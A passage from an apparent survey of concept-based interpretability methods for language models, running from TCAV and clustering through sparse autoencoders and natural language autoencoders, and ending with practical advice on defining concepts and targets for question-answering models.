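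Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. First, each collection occupies its own region of the activation space, and a linear classifier could easily tell most of them apart. The sentences furthest along a given direction therefore differ from one collection to the next. Second, similar sentences lie close together, so the top ten sentences for a direction often come from one cluster and share a subject, even if the direction doesn't represent that subject. Third, people sometimes see patterns that aren't there. One annotator reported an average of 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6.

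Unusual sentences contributed too, but they weren't the main cause. In the Quora data, the most distant 1% of sentences filled 48% of all top-ten places, but the illusion persisted after the researchers removed them.

Some directions did have a consistent meaning. The researchers divided the sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often each of 915 common tokens occurred in each group. Within a single collection, the frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23–30% of neuron-token pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady change in all four collections, still far more than expected by chance.

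Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish global concepts, whose direction holds for all texts, from dataset-level concepts, whose direction holds only for texts like those in one collection. A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences with no direction. They studied only the final layer in detail, but an informal look at two earlier layers suggested the same problem.

They advise researchers to test every interpretation on several datasets, and they give the same warning about directions used to measure or reduce bias. For example, a researcher who learns a CAV for praise from film reviews could check whether it also separates favourable from unfavourable sentences in product reviews and tweets, and whether its TCAV score stays similar on those texts.

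## Discovering concepts that nobody named in advance

TCAV and probes test only the concepts that a researcher thought of, so they could miss a film-review classifier's reliance on complaints about a film's length. The alternative is to search the activations for groups or directions, then work out what each one represents. This removes the need to collect a concept dataset, but someone still has to name the results, and a convincing name can be wrong.

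### Image segments and completeness

In 2019, Ghorbani and colleagues automated the search for concepts in image classifiers with a method called ACE. It cuts the pictures of a class into segments, such as a wheel or a patch of road, runs each segment through the network and clusters the segments that have similar activations. TCAV then uses the segments in each cluster as example pictures of a concept. A person looking through the clusters may recognise one as "wheel" and another as "road".

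The clusters could all have high TCAV scores and still leave out something important. In 2020, Yeh and colleagues proposed a completeness score, which measures how much of a classifier's performance a set of concepts can reproduce. To compute it, researchers train a small network to rebuild the layer's activations from each input's concept scores alone, then pass the rebuilt activations through the rest of the classifier. If the original classifier is right 90% of the time, guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the classifier is right 82% of the time with the rebuilt activations, the concepts' completeness is (82 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 0.8.

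ConceptSHAP divides this score among the concepts. Suppose "acting" alone has a completeness of 0.6, "plot" alone has 0.5, and the two together have 0.8. "Acting" adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.45. Likewise, "plot" gets 0.35. With more concepts, ConceptSHAP averages over every possible order. These averages are called Shapley values, a term from game theory.

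### Clusters of words in BERT

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, clustered words instead of image segments. They ran 250,000 sentences from news articles through BERT and recorded an activation vector for each occurrence of a word, so the same word could have different vectors in different sentences. When BERT split a word into several tokens, they averaged the tokens' vectors. Clustering 200,000 vectors takes about 400 GB of memory, so they reduced the roughly 5 million words to about 210,000 by leaving out function words, words that occurred only once and words that occurred more than ten times.

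The algorithm starts with every word in its own cluster, then repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the total squared distance between the words and their clusters' centres. Merging clusters of *n*₁ and *n*₂ words whose centres are a distance *d* apart adds *n*₁*n*₂*d*² / (*n*₁ + *n*₂). Two single words at a distance of 2 therefore add 2, while two clusters of ten words at the same distance add 20. Dalvi and colleagues stopped at 1,000 clusters, a number they chose by trial because two standard methods gave unreliable results. A different number would have produced broader or narrower concepts.

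Three annotators then examined 279 clusters from BERT's last layer, reading the words in their original sentences. They judged 243 of them, or 87.1%, to be meaningful, and needed 174 different labels to describe them. Some distinctions were so fine that researchers would be unlikely to think of testing for them. For example, one cluster contained decimal numbers used as percentages, and the cluster closest to it contained decimal numbers used for sums of money.

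Dalvi and colleagues also compared all 1,000 clusters with existing linguistic categories, counting a match when 90% of a cluster's words belonged to the same category. Only 30% of the clusters matched a part of speech and 23% a pattern of capitalisation, and no other set of categories matched more than 10%. When they reduced the parts of speech to nine broad ones, the share that matched rose to 50%. Probing BERT only for standard categories would have missed many of these clusters.

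The names researchers give to discovered clusters still need checking. One cluster combined "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt" with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny", even where the sentence gave no sign of the person's gender. Dalvi and colleagues labelled it "feminine roles" and saw it as a possible source of bias, but "people who look after a household" would fit the same words. Checking whether the cluster also contains "father" and "butler" could help decide between the two labels.

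The interpretability illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT is a reason for caution about the 87.1% figure, since a cluster found in news articles may not be coherent in novels. Clustering also ignores the model's output, so it can show at most that BERT encodes a concept.

### Choosing concepts by their effect

Even a complete set of concepts may include some the classifier doesn't use. *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (Zhao, Joty and colleagues, 2023) gives the analogy of ice cream sales and sunburn, which both increase in hot weather. Ice cream sales help predict sunburn, even though banning ice cream would not prevent it. Similarly, a concept can help reproduce a classifier's predictions merely because it tends to occur with something the classifier does use.

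Their method, HI-Concept, therefore looks for concepts whose removal changes the prediction. It gives each concept a vector and scores a text by multiplying this vector with the text's activations, setting low scores to zero. As in ConceptSHAP, a small network *g* rebuilds the activations from the scores *p*(*x*), and the rest of the classifier, *ψ*, turns them into class probabilities. If *p*₋ᵢ(*x*) stands for the same scores with concept *i* set to zero, the impact of that concept on text *x* is

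|*ψ*(*g*(*p*(*x*))) − *ψ*(*g*(*p*₋ᵢ(*x*)))|

Training adjusts the concept vectors and *g* together. It rewards them for reproducing the original predictions and activations, for keeping the concepts close to real examples and distinct from each other, and, unlike in ConceptSHAP, for having a large average impact.

Zhao and colleagues compared several methods on IMDb film reviews. These are some of the results for a small transformer that they had trained from scratch:

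| Method | Predictions recovered | Average impact of a concept | Change in recovered predictions when one concept is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | 85.2% | 0.001 | 0.01 points |
| k-means clustering | 83.6% | 0.047 | 2.59 points |
| ConceptSHAP | 84.4% | 0.031 | 1.30 points |
| HI-Concept | 88.8% | 0.150 | 11.06 points |

In the first row, principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most, recovered 85.2% of the predictions, yet removing any one of its directions changed almost nothing. Evidently, concepts can recover predictions without affecting them much. A low impact can also mean that concepts overlap, so the others compensate when one is missing. On BERT, removing a ConceptSHAP concept changed the share of recovered predictions by 0.06 points on average, compared with 9.47 for HI-Concept.

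HI-Concept scores higher on impact partly because its training rewards almost the same quantity that the test measures. The training and the test also both depend on *g*, which Zhao and colleagues trained themselves. Nothing in the training requires *g* to produce realistic activations when a concept is missing, so it could learn to react strongly to any missing concept, whether or not the original classifier used it. A more independent test would remove the concept from the text itself and run the unmodified classifier.

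### Training for concepts that people can understand

A concept with a large effect may still be hard to name. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes ease of description part of the training. Its model, ECO-Concept, starts with random concept vectors. The concepts compete for a limited amount of attention at each token, so most tokens end up associated with only a few concepts. The model sums each concept's attention over the whole text, and a linear layer predicts the class from these totals alone.

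In the first phase, the model learns to classify texts while keeping each concept consistent from text to text and different from the other concepts. A language model then reads the texts in which a concept is most active, with the attention values marked, and summarizes what they have in common. Another language model receives only this summary and some new texts, and highlights the words that fit the summary. If the summary is good, the highlighted words should be the ones with high attention values for the concept.

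Training adds a penalty for the difference between the two, and the penalty is larger for concepts that matter more to the prediction. If the language model finds no meaning in a concept, training reduces that concept's activity. Sun and colleagues repeat the process until the summaries stop changing.

On seven datasets, ECO-Concept was at least as accurate as an ordinary RoBERTa classifier. Its accuracy was 69.7% on restaurant reviews, compared with 68.2% for RoBERTa, and both scored 93.7% on film reviews. When Sun and colleagues rated whether the concepts had a clear meaning, ECO-Concept scored highest on six of the seven datasets. For film reviews it scored 0.65, compared with 0.40 for ConceptSHAP. The exception was a set of tweets, where ConceptSHAP scored 0.80 and ECO-Concept 0.60.

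However, Sun and colleagues trained a new model to have these concepts, so someone who needs to explain a classifier already in use would have to replace it to apply the method. The highlighted words can also mislead, because a text encoder mixes information between tokens. The attention on "refreshing" in a beer review may depend partly on the words around it.

### Sparse autoencoders

Clustering assigns each word to one group, but a word in a sentence usually has several properties at once. "Merkel" might be a surname, refer to a politician and be the first word of a sentence. A sparse autoencoder instead represents an activation vector as the sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set.

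If *h* is the activation vector, the autoencoder first computes a strength for every feature, *z* = ReLU(*Wh* + *b*), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then rebuilds the vector as *ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*, where each column of *D* is the direction of one feature. In the basic version, training minimises

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ *zᵢ*

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the vector, and the second penalises the total strength of the features, which keeps most of them at zero. Suppose a layer has two units and the features point along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (1.2, 1.6) equals 1.2 times the first feature plus 1.6 times the second, with a total strength of 2.8. It also equals 2 times the third feature alone, with a total strength of 2, so the autoencoder learns to use this second description because its penalty is lower. A layer can therefore have far more features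 than units, which is why the method appealed to researchers who believed that networks store concepts in superposition.

The training uses no labels and doesn't involve the model's output, so a feature may not match anything people recognise, and a familiar concept may have no feature of its own. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that these features have unpredictable gaps in coverage.

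Sparse autoencoders are at a disadvantage when the concept is known in advance. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) cites negative results from Smith and colleagues (2025), in which sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes. A probe learns from labelled examples of the concept, whereas an autoencoder has to find it without labels. A probe is therefore the better starting point for someone who has such examples. Autoencoders are more useful for suggesting concepts that nobody has thought to label.

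### Descriptions written by language models

An autoencoder can have millions of features, too many for people to examine, so language models now write most of the feature descriptions. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI established the usual procedure in 2023, when they had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron, together with the activation on each token, and wrote a short phrase such as "legal clauses". The same procedure works for the features of an autoencoder.

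To score a description of a neuron, a language model reads the description and some text, then predicts the neuron's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. For example, if the real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 6, and the predictions are 0, 2, 9 and 5, the score is 0.95. According to Feldhus and Kopf, only about 1,000 GPT-2 XL neurons, or one in 300, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8.

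A low score can mean that the neuron has no single meaning, that the description is poor, or that the model making the predictions is bad at the task. A high score can also be misleading, because a capable model may predict the activations well from patterns in the text even if the description is vague. Feldhus and Kopf add that descriptions tend to be too general and can change with the prompt or the model that writes them.

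Later scoring methods simplify the task or test something different. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced five of them. In detection, a language model only has to predict whether a passage would activate the feature. In fuzzing, it gets a passage with some words marked and determines whether those words fit the description. A model can also write new sentences that match the description, to test whether they activate the feature. This can expose a description that is too broad, since the new sentences will include cases that don't activate the feature. Tigges and colleagues included such a test, called input synthesis, in their 2026 study of neurons.

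These tests all concern the inputs that activate a feature. To learn whether the model uses the feature, researchers have to strengthen or remove it and check whether the output changes as the description implies. If strengthening a feature called "legal clauses" makes a model write about contracts, this supports the description by showing that the feature affects the output. Matching passages cannot show this. Feldhus and Kopf see a growing demand for such causal tests.

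### Readability and faithfulness

In *Evaluating Concept-based Explanations of Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) measured the readability of concepts, or how easy they are to understand, separately from how much they affect the model. They treated a neuron, an autoencoder feature and a CAV each as a formula that turns activations into a single number.

To test faithfulness, they changed the activations slightly along the concept's direction or removed the concept completely, then measured the change in the output. For a linear concept with direction *v*, the smallest change that removes it from an activation vector *h* is to subtract ((*v* · *h*) / (*v* · *v*))*v*. If *h* is (2, 1) and *v* is (0.6, 0.8), then *v* · *h* is 2 and *v* · *v* is 1, so the new vector is (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). Its dot product with *v* is zero, so it has no component along *v*.

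To measure readability, Li and colleagues collected the tokens that most activated a concept, along with the surrounding words that contributed most to the activation. A separate model turned each word into a vector, and the score was the cosine similarity between these vectors. One autoencoder feature responded to "north", "west", "east" and "South", which are clearly related, while another responded to "task", "carbohydrates", "radiation" and "musician", which are not. They used the same method to score the words that each concept made more likely in the output.

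Three people rated the readability of the same concepts from 1 to 5. The rank correlation between their ratings and the automatic score was 0.56 for input words and 0.67 for output words. The GPT-4 method of predicting activations did about as well for input words, at 0.54, but cost around a dollar per concept and gave less consistent results when repeated. For output words its correlation was only 0.09, which makes sense because its descriptions are based on inputs. Word similarity can miss a concept such as irony, because the words that express it may have little in common.

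The correlation between readability and faithfulness was only 0 to 0.3, so the concepts that are easiest to understand may not be the ones that most affect the output. If an analyst shows readers only the clearest concepts from a long list, the explanation will be plausible but may omit much of what drives the model.

Autoencoder features scored higher than neurons on every measure but lower than TCAV. The comparison with TCAV is weak because it compared a single CAV, trained on harmful questions, with averages over 100 features and 100 neurons. The main experiments also used only one layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model.

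Two years later, the advantage over neurons is disputed. Cammarata, who started the 2023 project on GPT-2 XL, recalls that it found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, far below Cammarata's 2026 estimate for Qwen3-32B. The two figures come from different models and standards, so they don't measure how much neurons themselves have changed. But better tools have clearly made neurons easier to describe, and Li and colleagues' ranking may not hold for current models. Their result for TCAV fits the later finding that probes outperform autoencoders on known concepts.

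### Translating activations into text

Sparse autoencoders find features, which must then be described in a separate step. *LatentQA* and natural language autoencoders combine the two steps by having a language model read activations and write about them. *LatentQA* trains a model on activations paired with questions and known answers, so that it can answer new questions about other activations. This limits the training to activations whose content researchers know or can guess.

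Natural language autoencoders don't need known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, start with two copies of the language model they want to explain. The first receives an activation vector in place of a token and writes a few paragraphs about it. The second reads only these paragraphs and tries to rebuild the vector. Anthropic explains that nobody can directly check what an activation encodes, so a description counts as good if it allows an accurate reconstruction.

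Both copies first learn from summaries of the text that produced each activation. Reinforcement learning then rewards the first copy for descriptions that help the second reconstruct the activation. The reconstructions account for about 30–40% of the variation in the activations at the start and about 60–80% after training.

This reward does not require the descriptions to be true. For a passage about a royal dynasty, a description might mention a king from that dynasty who doesn't appear in the text, and this may still help to rebuild the vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such descriptions usually get the theme right even when the details are false, and that claims are more reliable if they recur over several neighbouring tokens.

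They also tested whether the model uses what the text describes. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, along with related words, then rebuilt a vector from each version and added the difference to the model's activations. In about half of the attempts, the model ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead. This is good evidence that the model had planned the rhyme, though the failures suggest that the description captured only part of the plan.

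In another case, an early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model treated the user as possibly a Russian speaker. The researchers followed this lead to faulty training data, which confirmed it. Someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

Other tools give shorter readings. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the Jacobian lens, a method that uses one linear calculation per layer to list tokens for the concepts that the model represents there. The original averages gradients over many positions in many texts. The new version groups similar activations, averages the gradients separately for each group and mostly ignores the groups that give poor readings. In preliminary tests, it was better than the original at finding the intermediate steps of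 a model's reasoning.

Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. The team now favours work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their output reveals less and monitoring their activations directly becomes more urgent. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had described a similar change at Google DeepMind.

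Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their descriptions of activations in their audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Such descriptions are best treated as suggestions of concepts to test. For example, if a description mentions the user's occupation, one can collect texts that differ in occupation, train a probe, and test whether changing the occupation changes the model's output.

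## Defining a concept for question answering

An image classifier scores the same classes for every photo, so a researcher can measure how stripes affect the zebra logit across hundreds of zebra photos. But to test whether a question-answering model takes account of negation, such as the "not" in "The ferry did not run on Sunday", a researcher must first decide which number represents the answer, what counts as negation, which questions it could affect and which token's activations to read.

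In their survey *Explainability for Large Language Models*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) call defining useful concepts a "common pitfall" of concept-based explanations and add that the available datasets always limit the choice of concepts. Their example of TCAV on text is Captum's sentiment classifier, whose output means the same thing for every film review. The output of a question-answering model has no such fixed meaning.

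### The answer changes with the question

In a multiple-choice test, the first option may be "Paris" in one question and "1879" in the next. One can still calculate the gradient of the first option's score, but "first option" isn't a category that a concept could be evidence for.

This matters even if every question has the options "yes" and "no", in that order. Suppose a model answers twenty questions about passages that contain a negation, such as "The ferry did not run." For ten questions, the negation supports "yes" ("Did the ferry stay in port?"), and for the other ten it supports "no" ("Did the ferry run?"). The sensitivity of the first option's score to "negation" is 1.2 in the first ten and −1.2 in the other ten.

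| Target | Sensitivities | TCAV score | Mean | Mean absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the first option | 1.2 in ten questions, −1.2 in ten | 0.5 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Score of the option that the passage supports | 1.2 in all twenty | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Negation pushes the model towards the right answer in every question, but the positive and negative signs cancel out, giving a score of 0.5. Schnoor and colleagues would read that score as a neutral influence.

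The improvements to TCAV described earlier don't solve this. Repeating the analysis with more random sets would give about 0.5 each time, and the significance test would find no effect because it compares the scores with 0.5. Smooth votes also cancel out. Because Φ(−*x*) = 1 − Φ(*x*), the votes for 1.2 and −1.2 average exactly 0.5 for any steepness α.

One solution is to choose a target that means the same thing in every question, as in the table's second row. Another is to report the sizes of the sensitivities. *CEBaB* (2022), a study of how concepts affect text classifiers, uses the raw sensitivity of each text instead of TCAV's count.

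However, the mean absolute value is above zero even for a meaningless direction. If the sensitivities to a random direction were normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1.5, their mean absolute value would also be about 1.2. The value for negation is therefore evidence of an effect only if it is clearly higher than the values for random CAVs of the same length.

Comparing sizes between layers also requires a common scale, since a step of length 1 is a larger relative change in a layer with small activations than in one with large activations. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026), which examines models that grade language learners' speech, therefore multiplies each CAV by the average length of the layer's activation vectors.

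### Relations between question and passage

In question answering, many useful concepts describe how a passage relates to a question, whereas a person can recognize stripes from a photo alone. The sentence "The bridge opened in 1932" is the supporting fact if the question is when the bridge opened, but not if the question is who designed it. An example of the concept "supporting fact" therefore has to include both a question and a sentence.

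A CAV may be unable to represent such a relation in the earlier layers. Suppose one unit is 1 if the question asks for a date and −1 if it asks for a person. Another unit is 1 if the passage gives a date and −1 if it names a person. The question and passage match at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but not at (1, −1) or (−1, 1), and no straight line separates the matches from the mismatches. If a later layer multiplies the two activations, the product is 1 for matches and −1 for mismatches, which a linear classifier can separate. So a classifier can fail because the model hasn't yet combined the question with the passage, even if the concept examples are good.

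The contrasting examples need questions on the same topic as the passage. If one pairs a passage about a bridge with a random question about cooking, the CAV may represent little more than vocabulary shared by the question and passage. It is better to use two questions about the bridge, only one of which the passage answers. SQuAD 2.0, a large dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, is useful because it includes unanswerable questions that people wrote to resemble answerable ones.

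### Concepts that matter to only some questions

Most questions don't depend on a negation. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 questions in a test do. If the sensitivity is positive in all 50 and its sign is random in the other 950, about 50 + 475 = 525 sensitivities are positive. The TCAV score is then about 0.525, although the concept has a consistent effect wherever it is relevant.

Before looking at any sensitivities, the analyst should select the questions that the concept could affect. Selecting the questions with the largest sensitivities would make almost any concept seem important.

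Other questions require different concepts. Answering "Who paid for it?" requires identifying what "it" refers to, and answering "Is the bridge longer than the tunnel?" requires comparing two lengths. A language model can propose concepts for each question separately, but a concept that applies to only one question can't support a general claim about the model being explained.

### Overlapping concepts without outlines

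Network dissection depends on Broden, an image dataset in which people outlined objects such as lamps and cats. Sajjad and colleagues define a concept in text as "a coherent fragment of knowledge", and for many such fragments it is unclear which words to mark. In "The ferry did not run on Sunday", one annotator might mark only "not" as the negation, while another marks "did not run on Sunday". A unit that fired only on "not" would have an IoU of 1 with the first annotation but 0.2 with the second, because "not" is one of the five words marked. A skill such as combining facts is even harder to mark, because it involves the question and at least two sentences.

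Concepts in questions also tend to occur together. Questions that start with "how many" usually have a number as the answer and often require counting. A CAV for counting is therefore likely to be entangled with the phrase "how many" and with numeric answers.

A version of Broden for question answering would need texts labelled with the question type, the answer type, the reasoning involved, the supporting sentences and the people described. Existing datasets label one or two of these, and each uses different texts. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that different text collections occupy different regions of BERT's activation space. If the examples of one concept come from Wikipedia questions and those of another from hand-written stories, the two CAVs may therefore differ mainly because their sources do.

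### Which token to read

A question-answering input contains a passage, a question and often a list of options, and the model computes activations for every token in them. In a model that processes text from left to right, the activations for a passage token such as "not" can't depend on a question that comes later. A concept that relates the passage to the question can then be read only from tokens that come after both. If the question comes first, the activations for passage tokens can also represent the relation. Models such as BERT use the text on both sides of a token, so the order matters less.

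Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, look for different quantities at two token positions. At the last token of the prompt, before the model has answered, they look for how concentrated its answer probabilities are, measured as the sum of their squares. Two answers with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 give a concentration of 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, while four equally likely answers give 0.25. At the last token of an answer, they look for how probable that answer is compared with the others. A CAV trained at one position may therefore represent something different from a CAV trained at the other, even if both use the same labels.

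The token position also limits what a sensitivity can show. Information about a negation may stay in the passage tokens until a late layer, where attention passes it to the last token. At an earlier layer, the sensitivity at the last token could then be near zero even though the answer depends on the negation. Reading several layers, or adding up the sensitivities of several tokens, reduces the chance of missing this dependence.

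Defining a concept also involves choosing the prompt around the text. Hazenoot and colleagues found that prompts that define the concept worked better than a bare sentence or a short question. Even replacing "Answer:" with "Final answer:" changed the accuracy of the concept vectors in one model by 5.6 percentage points. A prompt that defines negation might produce a clearer CAV, but it also draws the model's attention to negation. An explanation of how the model normally answers should therefore use its usual prompt.

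### Choosing the number to explain

The formula for conceptual sensitivity works with any number that has a gradient. With CLIP, which matches pictures to captions, Wenkmann and Garreau used the similarity between a zebra picture and its caption instead of a class logit. A question-answering model has several numbers that could be used in the formula.

| Target | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Score of one option | How strongly the model supports an option, before comparing it with the others |
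| Gap between two options | Which of the two options the model prefers, and by how much |
| Span-boundary scores | Where in the passage the model thinks the answer begins and ends |
| Log-probability of an answer string | How likely the model is to write an answer in exactly these words |
| Correctness | Whether the answer agrees with the answer key |

A single option's score can change without affecting the answer. If three options have logits of 3, 2 and 1 and the concept adds 1 to each, every option has a positive sensitivity, but the probabilities stay the same because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

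The gap between two options avoids this. If options A and B have logits *z*ᴀ and *z*ʙ, then their probabilities have the ratio exp(*z*ᴀ) / exp(*z*ʙ), so

*z*ᴀ − *z*ʙ = log(*p*ᴀ / *p*ʙ)

Raising the gap by 1.2 multiplies the ratio by about 3.3, which turns even odds into roughly 77% to 23% between these two options. With more than two options, the gap doesn't show whether the concept also moves probability to or from the others.

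A model may also prefer the letter "A" regardless of which answer it labels. Yu and colleagues therefore present the options in several orders, so that each answer appears equally often in each position, and average the scores. With two options, if being listed as "A" adds 0.5 to an answer's logit, the difference between the two answers' logits is 0.5 too large in one order and 0.5 too small in the other, so the errors cancel in the average. This works only if being listed as "A" adds the same amount to every answer's logit.

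In extractive question answering, the model gives each token in the passage one score as the start of the answer and another as the end, and a span's score is the sum of its start and end scores. Suppose the passage contains the sentence "The bridge opened in May 1932." The start score is 4.0 for "May" and 3.5 for "1932", and the end score for "1932" is 5.0. The model answers "May 1932", which scores 9.0, rather than "1932", which scores 8.5. A concept that raised the start score of "1932" by 1 would change the answer to "1932", but the year would be the same. A test of whether a concept affects which fact the model selects should therefore compare spans that express different facts.

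The log-probability of an answer string is also sensitive to wording. Yu and colleagues use the term "answer basin" for all the texts that give the same answer. Suppose the model writes "1879" with probability 0.3, "In 1879" with 0.2 and "He was born in 1879" with 0.1, for a total of 0.6. If a concept makes the model write fuller sentences, these probabilities might become 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The log-probability of the string "1879" then falls by 1.1, although the total probability of the answer is still 0.6.

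One can estimate the total probability of an answer by sampling many responses and counting those that mean the same, but this count has no gradient. A practical alternative is to list the most likely wordings, add their probabilities and take the logarithm of the sum. The result depends on which wordings are listed, and with open questions it can be unclear whether two wordings count as the same answer. Partly for this reason, Yu and colleagues used fixed answer options in many of their experiments.

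Correctness has no useful gradient either, because a small change in the activations usually doesn't change whether the answer is right. The usual substitute is the difference between the model's scores for the correct answer and a wrong one. This indicates whether a concept helps the model answer correctly, which is different from explaining why the model gave its answer.

A direction intended to represent correctness may also represent something else. Yu and colleagues calculated the average difference between a model's activations for correct and wrong answers, then added this vector to the activations of Gemma-3-4B as it answered. On two datasets, the vector favoured whichever answer the model already assigned the higher probability, whether it was correct or wrong. Averaging over questions where the model initially favoured the correct answer and those where it favoured the wrong one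 could hide this effect, as in the negation example. The experiment covers only one small model, but it gives a good reason to report such groups separately.

*Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024), another version of the study of readable concepts discussed earlier, gives more ways to measure a concept's effect. It measures the effect on the logit of the token the model predicted, the logit of the true next token, the training loss, and the divergence between the output probabilities before and after a change. The gradient of the loss gave inconsistent results on different parts of the data. The predicted and true tokens gave similar results because a well-trained model's prediction is usually right. The two tokens differ when the model is wrong, which is often when its output needs explaining.

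A sensible default target for explaining a model's answer is the gap in score between that answer and its closest rival. The analyst should choose the rival from the original output and keep it fixed, because otherwise the target can change partway through the analysis.

### Where the concepts can come from

The form of the question is the easiest property to label. HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from two Wikipedia articles, labels each one as a comparison or a "bridge" question, in which the first fact leads to the second. Researchers could use these labels to test whether a model treats comparisons differently, for instance if it tends to choose whichever thing the question mentions first. But the first few words often reveal the type, so the CAV may represent words like "which" or "how many" instead of the type itself. Including rewordings such as "Name the year in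 which" alongside "When" makes this less likely.

A concept can also be the type of answer that a question calls for. The TREC question collection has labels for people, places, numbers and other types. DROP, a dataset of questions that often require arithmetic, separates answers into numbers, dates and pieces of text. These labels could explain why a model picks a date instead of a name.

Concepts that describe an answer's type, such as "date" or "number", can't explain why a model picks the wrong date. *Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA* (2020) examined questions that required a number and found that BERT's later layers gave importance to many other numbers in the passage, yet the model was still usually right. Recognising numbers evidently narrowed down the candidates but didn't determine which one was correct. A concept activation vector (CAV) for "number" would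 probably have little effect on the difference between two numbers' scores, since it would raise both.

Reasoning skills seem closest to what people want to know. CondaQA has questions about passages with negations, and edited versions of the passages in which annotators reworded the negation, changed what it applied to or removed it. Quoref's questions require coreference, which means working out which person or thing an expression refers to. Sugawara and colleagues annotated samples from several datasets with the skills that each question requires. For skills that come in degrees, such as the number of facts to combine, *ICON decomposition* mentions regression concept vectors, which replace the yes-or-no label with a quantity.

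Skill labels describe what a person would need to do to answer a question, which may not be what the model does. In 2019, Min and colleagues showed that a model that considered one paragraph at a time could answer many of HotpotQA's questions, although the questions were meant to require two. A CAV trained on such questions could represent their style rather than the combining of facts. In that case, high accuracy for "combining facts" would not be evidence that the model combines facts.

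In HotpotQA, annotators also marked the sentences that support each answer, which in the standard version are in two of ten paragraphs. The remaining sentences can serve as contrasts. Comparing the two sets could help show whether a model answers from the passage or from what it learned in training. However, the supporting sentences tend to share words with the question and contain the answer, so the contrasts should include irrelevant sentences that do the same. Annotators may also have missed sentences that support the answer equally well.

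BBQ covers attributes of people in nine social categories, including age, disability, nationality and religion. A typical passage mentions two people from different groups. One version doesn't contain enough information to answer the question, so the correct option is that nobody can tell. Another version adds the missing information. If a model chooses, for example, the older person when the information is missing, this suggests that it relies on a stereotype.

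The label "old person" has to apply to the answer option that refers to the older man, because labelling whole passages would not separate the examples if every passage about age mentions both an old man and a young one. The target should be the difference between the model's outputs for the two men's options. BBQ also pairs negative questions, such as who struggled with a ticket machine, with non-negative ones, such as who found it easy. A model that relied on the stereotype would favour the older man for the first and the younger man for the second, so the two kinds of question need separate scores. Even then, a CAV from one set of hand-written templates may not represent age in ordinary text.

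### What researchers have tried

Nine arXiv searches and two web searches, done by late 2026, found no study that applied TCAV or network dissection to a text question-answering model. Seven of the arXiv searches were about TCAV, one about dissection and one about questions on images. Such a study may still exist, especially if it uses different terms.

The closest example of a concept defined for question answering is the concept activation vector (CAV) that Li and colleagues trained on harmful questions and answers, with random texts as the contrast. The tokens that most activated it included "fraudulent", "violence" and "stealing", and it made words such as "illegal" and "unlawful" more likely in the output. Li and colleagues used it to compare explanation methods, not to explain how a model answers questions. Because the contrast was random text, the CAV may represent crime as a topic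 or the question-and-answer format as well as harmfulness. Harmless questions about crime would be a better contrast.

Yu and colleagues studied question answering using vectors that resemble CAVs, but they tested broad labels such as correctness and safety, not concepts in the question or passage. Wenkmann and Garreau's CAVs for LLaVA, a model that can answer questions about images, represented visual concepts. Their text experiments covered only film reviews.

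An analyst who uses TCAV for question answering therefore has no established concept dataset or target to copy, and has to justify both choices.

### Writing a definition that two annotators can apply

A concept such as "negation" is too vague to label consistently. The following procedure turns it into a rule that two people can apply independently.

1. Write down the claim that the explanation should test, for example that the model's answer depends on a negation in the passage. This also determines the target, here the gap between the answer that the passage supports and the one it would support without the negation.
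2. Decide what each label applies to: a question, a sentence, a question and passage together, or one of the options. Negation in this sense belongs to the question and passage together, since the same "not" can be irrelevant to another question.
3. Write a yes-or-no rule that doesn't mention the model. One possibility is: "Answer yes if the sentence that answers the question contains a negating word, and removing it would change the correct answer."
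4. Find borderline cases and add a decision on each to the rule. Annotators need to know whether "rarely", "failed to" and "without" count, and what to do if the negation is only in the question.
5. If the analysis needs marked words, specify exactly which ones. "Mark only the negating word" is easier to follow than "mark the negation".
6. Give each example a contrast that differs as little as possible, such as the same question with the negation removed from the passage. Balance the correct answers, the order of the options and the length of the texts between the two sets.
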